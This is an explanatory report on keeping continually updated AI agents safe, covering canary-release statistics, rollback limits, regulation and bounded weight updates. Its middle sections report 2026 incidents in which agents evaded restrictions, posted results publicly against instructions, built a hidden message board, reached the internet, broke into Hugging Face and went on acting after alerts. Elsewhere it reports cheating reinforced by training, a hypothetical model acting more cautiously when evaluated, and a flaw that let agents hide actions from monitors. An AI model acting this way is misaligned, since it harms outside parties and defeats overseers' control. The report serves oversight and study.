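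Small trials do catch faults that offline tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it often kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each step separately.

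OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. The replay was approximate because the model doesn't always repeat an action and OpenAI couldn't recreate every environment perfectly.

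If the canary looks good, the company widens the release. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives typical stages of 10%, 50% and 100%. The canary lasts a few hours to a day and can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes, while smaller changes become measurable only in the later stages. The company keeps monitoring after full release and rolls the update back if it sees a bad result at any point. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That is a large benefit for little effort, though most incidents would still happen.

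For systems that process long jobs, Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one job takes. An agent that spends two weeks on a project would therefore need a canary of two weeks or more. Google also recommends that one version handle each job from start to finish, because results are hard to interpret when both versions work on the same job. For an agent, that probably means assigning whole projects or whole customers to the canary.

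### What a clean canary rules out

A hypothetical agent handles 10 million tasks a day. Its developer wants to know how often a new checkpoint takes a seriously harmful action, such as deleting a customer's database. The developer sends 1% of tasks to the checkpoint for six hours. The checkpoint completes 25,000 tasks, and nobody finds a failure.

Suppose each task fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tasks in a row succeed is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

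$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives:

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 25,000 clean tasks, the bound is 3/25,000, or 0.012%. The true rate may be far lower, but the canary can't rule out a rate of 0.012%, which would mean 1,200 failures a day at full release.

| Share of traffic and duration | Clean tasks | Daily failures still possible at full release |
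|---|---|---|
| 1% for one hour | 4,167 | 7,200 |
| 1% for six hours | 25,000 | 1,200 |
| 1% for a week | 700,000 | 43 |
| 10% for a day | 1 million | 30 |
| 1% for 300 days | 30 million | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10 million, which is one failure a day at full traffic, takes 30 million tasks without a failure. At 1% of traffic, running that many tasks takes 300 days.

These figures are optimistic, because real tasks are not independent. If the 25,000 tasks came from 500 customers who each sent 50 nearly identical requests, the canary would be closer to 500 independent tests, and the bound would rise to 0.6%, or 60,000 failures a day. Assigning whole customers to the canary keeps the comparison clean but increases this clustering. The rule also holds only if someone notices every failure. If users report only one in ten, the original bound of 1,200 failures a day rises to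 12,000.

Frequent updates leave even less time to collect evidence. Google says a team releasing 20 times a day needs much shorter canaries than one releasing weekly, and it strongly advises running only one canary at a time. If the hypothetical agent got a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, a 1% canary lasting the full five hours would cover about 20,800 tasks. Up to 1,440 failures a day would still be possible, and no time would be left for the wider stages.

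Sending all traffic to the new checkpoint wouldn't provide enough evidence either. In five hours it would complete about 2.1 million tasks, enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 700,000. The developer could pool clean tasks from many successive checkpoints, but only by assuming that the updates between them didn't change the failure rate, which is what the canary is meant to test.

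Targeted offline tests can partly make up for this. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, 25,000 tests of that situation cover it as often as 250 million ordinary tasks would, and a developer can run them in hours. These tests help only with situations that someone has thought of, so OpenAI's practice of turning observed failures into new tests is valuable.

### How small changes add up

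Most agents will fail sometimes, so a developer usually asks whether the new checkpoint fails more often than the old one. If the old checkpoint fails once in 10,000 tasks, it should fail two or three times in a canary of 25,000 tasks, and a checkpoint that fails twice as often should fail about five times. But a checkpoint that is just as reliable as the old one will also fail five or more times in about 11% of canaries, so a developer can easily mistake a doubled failure rate for bad luck.

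Much smaller changes can pass every comparison and still add up. If each update multiplies the failure rate by 1 + g, the rate after n updates is:

$$r_n=r_0(1+g)^n$$

An agent updated every five hours gets 144 updates in 30 days. If each update raises the failure rate by 1% of its previous value, the rate ends the month about 4.2 times as high as it began.

No canary would detect a single step of that size. Each version would have to complete about 800 million tasks for a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000 to reach twice its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance alone. That is 80 days of the hypothetical agent's entire traffic for each version.

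A fixed reference checkpoint, which helps expose gradual poisoning, also reveals this drift. If the developer keeps the checkpoint from the start of the month and sends it a little traffic, the difference after 144 updates is fourfold, so only about 20,000 tasks on each version are needed to reach the same statistical standard. The customers who stay on the reference serve as a holdback group.

Both versions need to run at the same time on similar work. Google warns against comparing a service before and after a change, because time is one of the largest causes of variation. An agent might delete more files in December than in November only because customers are clearing out old projects.

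A reference checkpoint also goes out of date. After six months it will lack information about new software libraries, so it may do worse than the current checkpoint on most coding tasks even if the current one has become careless. The comparison is therefore most useful for behaviour that should stay the same, such as asking permission before deleting something. It also can't reveal a fault that both checkpoints share. For example, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored would have been a poor reference for measuring flattery.

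Google recommends absolute standards as well, because a canary and its control can get worse together. An agent's developer might stop all updates if unauthorised deletions exceed one in 100,000 tasks, regardless of how the latest checkpoint compares with the previous one. This requires someone to decide beforehand how much harm to tolerate.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back an agent restores its earlier weights but does not recall the emails it has sent. If it has changed a customer's accounting system, someone has to find and reverse each change, and other people may already have acted on the wrong figures. A data leak is even harder to reverse, because nobody can make everyone who copied the data delete it.

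Google's example of a 5% canary assumes that damage is proportional to the number of failed requests, and a footnote in the chapter excludes incidents such as data leaks. A canary makes a leak less likely by exposing fewer customers, but a leak during the canary can be as serious as one after full release.

OpenAI's long-running model provided a harmless example. While working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found an improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the competition's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub, and the model got around its restrictions to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Closing the post would also have been too late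 if it had contained a customer's password.

The expected number of lasting failures can be written as:

$$H=N\times f\times T\times s$$

Here N is the number of tasks per hour, f is the failure rate, T is the number of hours until detection, and s is the share of failures that nobody can reverse. The hypothetical agent handles about 417,000 tasks an hour, so a failure rate of 0.012% causes 50 failures an hour. If the developer takes ten hours to notice and a fifth of the failures are irreversible, a full release causes 100 irreversible failures. A 1% canary with the same fault and detection time would cause one. If detection took three days, as it did with GPT-4o, a full release would cause 720 irreversible failures.

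Developers can reduce the share of failures that can't be undone without knowing which update will go wrong. For example, they could hold outgoing emails for 15 minutes and move deleted files to a store from which customers can recover them for a month. If this cut the share from a fifth to a fiftieth, the 100 lasting failures would fall to ten. Such delays would annoy some customers, and they don't help when an agent reveals a secret to someone who is already reading its output.

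The formula gives all failures equal weight, whether a lost draft or a leaked medical record. It also assumes a steady failure rate, but an agent that finds a way around a restriction may pass it on to other agents, making later hours more dangerous than earlier ones.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's 2026 incidents are the best public evidence of how long a frontier developer takes to detect and stop misbehaving agents. They happened in internal tests and training runs, and none involved a released model that was learning from its users. But a developer that updated a released agent would depend on the same kinds of monitoring and shutdown.

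OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack to the training of several research models that the company did not intend to release. For many training tasks, the company had not given the agents internet access or any way to communicate with each other. On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a shared internal service. This grew into a message board, and agents also found ways to access the internet.

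One internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response didn't realise how significant they were. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage of the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and continued its cybersecurity tests. The rebuild erased the message board but didn't change the model. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had a new message board on 8 July, the same day the rebuild was completed.

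Starting on 11 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data, and some agents copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and 68 days after the first note. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day.

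METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part (METR, 2026). The rule of three assumes that each task is an independent trial. That assumption fails when agents can share what they find, because one agent's discovery can lead to hundreds of failures. A clean record from agents working alone is therefore weak evidence about that risk.

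OpenAI thinks training may also have contributed to the attack. In one of the training runs behind the model, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common and that training had then reinforced them. This is the part of the incident closest to the danger of continual learning, because an agent that earns a reward by breaking one restriction can become more likely to break the next.

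OpenAI had safeguards that probably would have helped, but it wasn't using them in these tests. In later experiments, the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but by August the company already knew what to look for.

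Afterwards, OpenAI extended this monitoring to training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It also introduced a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

### The September run that didn't stop

A real case soon tested that rule. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to use a stored copy of the web to find information about a person. It reached the live internet through a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

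NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that this time the monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and this led to confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. T in the formula should therefore cover the time until the agent stops, because the agent can keep acting after an alert.

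The September case was much better than July's, with a delay of hours instead of weeks. The training reward had also correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, so training was not reinforcing it. OpenAI still decided not to resume training that model.

Other problems took much longer to come to light. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. No nonpublic information appears to have leaked, but private data posted the same way would have had months to spread.

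### Pausing and restarting

After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research work that could run code or reach the internet. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, and reported great cost and delay to its research. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

After the September incident, OpenAI began a second, broader pause, stopping all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI would restart only after verifying that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards.

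Neither condition specified an acceptable failure rate or how many tests without a failure would be enough. The company must therefore judge its own readiness while each day of delay costs it money. A numerical target would be hard to set for agents that search for weaknesses, since their next attempt may differ from all the tested ones. But without a target, outsiders can't easily tell whether a restart is premature.

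Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's figure for the length of the pause. The 11 days seem to count from the incident on 20 September, since Condon dates the decision to halt development to the 25th. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped in several ways, including by reaching the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

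The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found several further vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evidence that monitoring works comes mostly from the cases it caught, so a fault that hides actions from the monitor would also make the monitor's record look better.

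In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central shutdown system for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Every research job needs the system's permission each time it requests output from a model, so the shutdown doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction. The models also stop if Control Room fails.

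The hypothetical agent with 50 failures an hour would fail 125 more times if shutdown came two and a half hours after the alert, but less than once on average if it came after 35 seconds. Faster shutdown helps only after someone or something has decided to intervene, so by itself it would not have shortened the eight days in July when the attack went undetected. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying job can keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent has already started might therefore continue deleting files. The system covers OpenAI's research and not its customers' agents, and OpenAI has not published independent performance tests or figures on how often it has used the system.

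OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case, a written argument for why a job is safe, before agents can run in its research systems. This forces engineers to state their assumptions, but those assumptions can still be wrong. The September run also had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but the run was not stopped promptly.

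The number of known incidents has kept growing. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. On 16 November California's attorney general sued the company over the safety of its testing, citing at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

OpenAI has also agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its internal systems, including experimental models, intermediate checkpoints, training data and monitoring. Outside researchers could use the intermediate checkpoints to check for gradual drift themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's comparisons. But Apollo can study only the models and training periods it has agreed on with OpenAI in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

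## Legal rules for products that change after approval

A safety evaluation describes the checkpoint evaluators tested, so it can go out of date as soon as the weights change. An agent that gets a new checkpoint every five hours would go through more than 60 of them during a two-week evaluation.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how evaluation results can become outdated without an attack. Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws than its evaluation suggested. Other users object when it refuses a request, saying they need the answer for authorised security testing. Many are telling the truth, so a model that learns from satisfied users becomes increasingly willing to comply. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions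 that evaluators ask, and behave more cautiously with evaluators than with other users.

Testing more often helps only partly, because a model that trains on its conversations may also train on the evaluators' questions. It could then learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Developers could exclude evaluators' sessions from the training data, but only if they can identify them. They couldn't do this if a regulator tested through ordinary accounts to keep the model from recognising the tests.

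The Initiative proposes four responses and considers none of them fully developed:

- Drift bounds would keep a model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far.
- Update logs would record what the model learned in use, so that investigators could work out how its behaviour changed.
- Separate components would hold the safety behaviour and the parts that learn.
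- Continuous certification would replace one-off approval, with regulators watching the model's behaviour in real time.

Update logs are probably the easiest to introduce, since a developer needs similar records to remove a poisoner's data. Separating the components is harder because refusals share weights with other skills. The Initiative also hopes researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after every update. Such checks could reveal damage before behaviour changes, but the tools for them don't exist yet.

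### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulation is the most detailed precedent. American manufacturers generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new AI device and to make any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Software that retrained every month could therefore need 12 applications a year. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

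The FDA published its recommendations for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It issued the current edition on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. Both editions recommend a plan with three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether they will be automatic, and whether every device will get the same one. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

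One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. A retrained version that detects 94% in testing could pass, but the test would need to include roughly 1,500 real emergencies to show with 95% confidence that the true figure is above 93%.

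The manufacturer then finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The model's false alarm rate and sensitivity are as good as before, but the plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application before it can advertise this ability.

A planned change can still fall outside the plan if the manufacturer tests it differently from how the plan specified. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it too must apply again. Departing from an approved plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

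The patient monitor's margin is also measured against the original device rather than the latest version, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed over many updates. A real device, Fibresolve, had to meet a similar requirement. Its software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to reach the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original (specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The company also compared the updated version's results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's.

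Most manufacturers don't have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

Some devices with a plan don't learn during use. Fibresolve, for example, is locked, so its model stays the same until the company releases an update. Software can't lawfully make significant changes by itself without an approved plan, so at most 28 of the 168 devices could do this, and the true number is probably much smaller. The FDA accepts plans with automatic updates in principle, but it calls this an evolving area and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what the software may change.

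### Europe's exemption for planned learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires another assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

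Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore plan for monthly retraining on new job applications, but would probably need a new assessment to use the same software to decide which employees to dismiss.

Article 15(4) covers the feedback loops that affect recommender systems. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, screening software that trains only on the performance of people the company hired gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done. The article requires suitable countermeasures but doesn't specify any. One option would be to interview a few randomly chosen applicants.

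The exemption may be hard to use. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell medical AI with a static model. A proposed reform of EU device law would add change plans like the American ones, but they would cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, which makers of innovative devices often can't do.

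The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

General-purpose models have separate rules, and developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to write a report on the risks of each of their most powerful models. They must update this report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as further training that changes what the model can do. If the cause is a deliberate change, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

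These rules suit numbered releases better than constant learning. A model that changed every five hours would produce about 880 checkpoints in six months. Each change might be too small to undermine the last report, but together the changes could.

### When a frontier model needs another assessment

Developers' own policies and American state laws also depend on deciding when a model has changed enough. The table compares the main triggers.

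| Policy or law | What triggers a new assessment or report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new frontier model, an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a major change in how people can use a model |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 (2024) | A fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements from further training and better ways of using the model |
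| Anthropic's policy, version 3 (2026) | Regular risk reports, planned for every three to six months |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one |

California requires a report when a developer releases a frontier model, and large developers must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in it. But the law leaves large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

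A trigger based on the size of a single change can miss gradual drift unless the developer compares each checkpoint with the last fully assessed one. Reassessments on fixed dates also catch accumulated change, but they may do so months late.

Another weakness of OpenAI's trigger for an unexpectedly large gain is that the company has to measure the gain before it can know that an assessment is due. It would therefore need to run some quick tests on every update, even if full assessments were rare.

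Computing power is also an unreliable guide to which models need regulation. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) points out that some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If models learn from individual users, each user could have a different model, and the original training run would reveal less about what each one can do. California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but this helps little if a customer's copy could acquire a dangerous skill with little training.

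Learning from individual users also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have no way to detect the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. An update log would help a court reconstruct what happened, but the court would still need a legal rule for assigning responsibility.

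Regulators could respond by monitoring models in use. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest this for models that drift into unsafe behaviour, as a complement to evaluations before release. They add that much depends on how continual learning works in practice. If each user has a separate model, however, monitoring could mean inspecting what each person has taught it, which Wilf-Townsend warns would raise serious privacy concerns.

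### Limits that software can enforce

A change plan is easier to enforce if the training software can't make a forbidden change. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to provide this by calculating a region of safe weights before the update begins. Every set of weights in the region must satisfy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta',x,y)\right]\leq\delta$$

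Here θ′ is any set of weights in the region, φ is the model's error on an example x with correct answer y, E is the average over the original task, and δ is the highest error the developer will accept. With δ at 10%, every model in the region gets at least 90% of the original task right.

The simplest region is a box, with a minimum and maximum for each weight. Suppose one weight is 0.50 and may range from 0.45 to 0.60. If training on new data moves it to 0.70, the software sets it back to 0.60. The guarantee holds whatever the new data contain, including poisoned examples, and it would also cover training methods invented after the developer calculated the box.

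The guarantee is statistical because the developer has only a sample of the original task. The measured worst-case error has to be below δ by a margin:

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

N is the number of test examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and a β of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires a worst case of at least 93.9% on the test set. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 150 million examples. This formula suits ordinary accuracy much better than an agent's rare, disastrous failures, for which tighter formulas exist.

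Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small networks. One, which recognised handwritten digits, had two convolutional layers with eight channels each. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds with ordinary training. In their experiments with language models, they froze the large models and updated only a small classifier that used the models' output to detect hate speech or judge sentiment. The guarantee covered the classifier's accuracy, not what a language model might write.

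Larger networks are harder because the uncertainty grows from layer to layer. If each of ten layers could multiply a signal by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the output could be anywhere from 35% to 259% of its original size. The method also counts some combinations of values that can't occur, which widens the range further. To keep the guarantee, it may have to freeze the early layers almost completely.

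The box may also be too small for the network to learn the next task. In one digit test, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from that task to decide which weights should stay free to change. The method therefore works best when the developer knows roughly what the model will have to learn. The FDA's plans also require this knowledge.

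Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, offer a different guarantee for much larger models. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight as one of 16 values, which takes four bits. Suppose the nearest stored values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 then rounds to 0.20. The method lets a weight of 0.20 move anywhere in that interval, called its cell, so rounding always gives back the released model. In compact form:

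$$w_i=\hat{w}_i+M_i\tanh(z_i)$$

Here ŵ is the stored weight, M is the distance it may safely move, and z is a number that training adjusts. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot in principle push the weight out of its cell. In a model with 27 billion parameters, all 24 billion weights covered by the method rounded back correctly. In two long runs on a smaller model, one weight in 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update.

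The practical benefit is narrower, because a developer can also recover a release by keeping a copy. A hospital could keep the approved file on its devices, add an update as a separate file and later remove the update exactly. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original safety tests apply to the updated model. In one experiment every weight stayed inside its cell but the model became useless at predicting text, so a regulator that approved every update within these limits would approve some broken models.

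The method also weakens the model's abilities. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the share of new facts learned fell from 76% for the first task to 38% for the sixth. Over a full cycle of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped by 13.7 points. A developer can make more room by compressing the updated model again, but this creates a new released file. A change plan could allow the removable updates only if they pass behavioural tests, and require a full assessment of each new file.

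### One alarm or any task

The intensive care monitor's purpose fits in one sentence, and it either sounds an alarm or stays silent. Its manufacturer can set a minimum for sensitivity, a maximum for false alarms, and rules for which patients to include in the test. These few limits cover most of what could go wrong with the model's predictions.

A general agent has no comparable list. "Become better at helping customers" isn't specific enough for an FDA plan, because it doesn't establish which tests an update must pass. The agent's intended use is also so broad that almost any new behaviour could fall within it. An update that made an agent better at fixing programs could also make it better at breaking into them.

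The FDA also treats a new skill differently from an improvement in an old one. In one of its examples, a company retrains software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, using the same images, to detect collapsed lungs. The company needs a new application even though the software is just as accurate at the new task. If regulators treated agents this way, each new skill would need approval, even though learning new skills is the main reason to let an agent keep learning.

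A narrower plan might work. For example, a developer could let a coding agent learn one customer's style and software libraries through a separate adapter, while its permissions stayed fixed. Every update would have to pass hidden tests that compare the agent with the originally approved checkpoint. The tests would check whether its programs work, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it asks before deleting files. If the agent became markedly better at hacking, the updates would stop until someone had reassessed it. An update could still change behaviour that the plan didn't mention, and an agent that can run commands has far more such behaviours than an alarm does.
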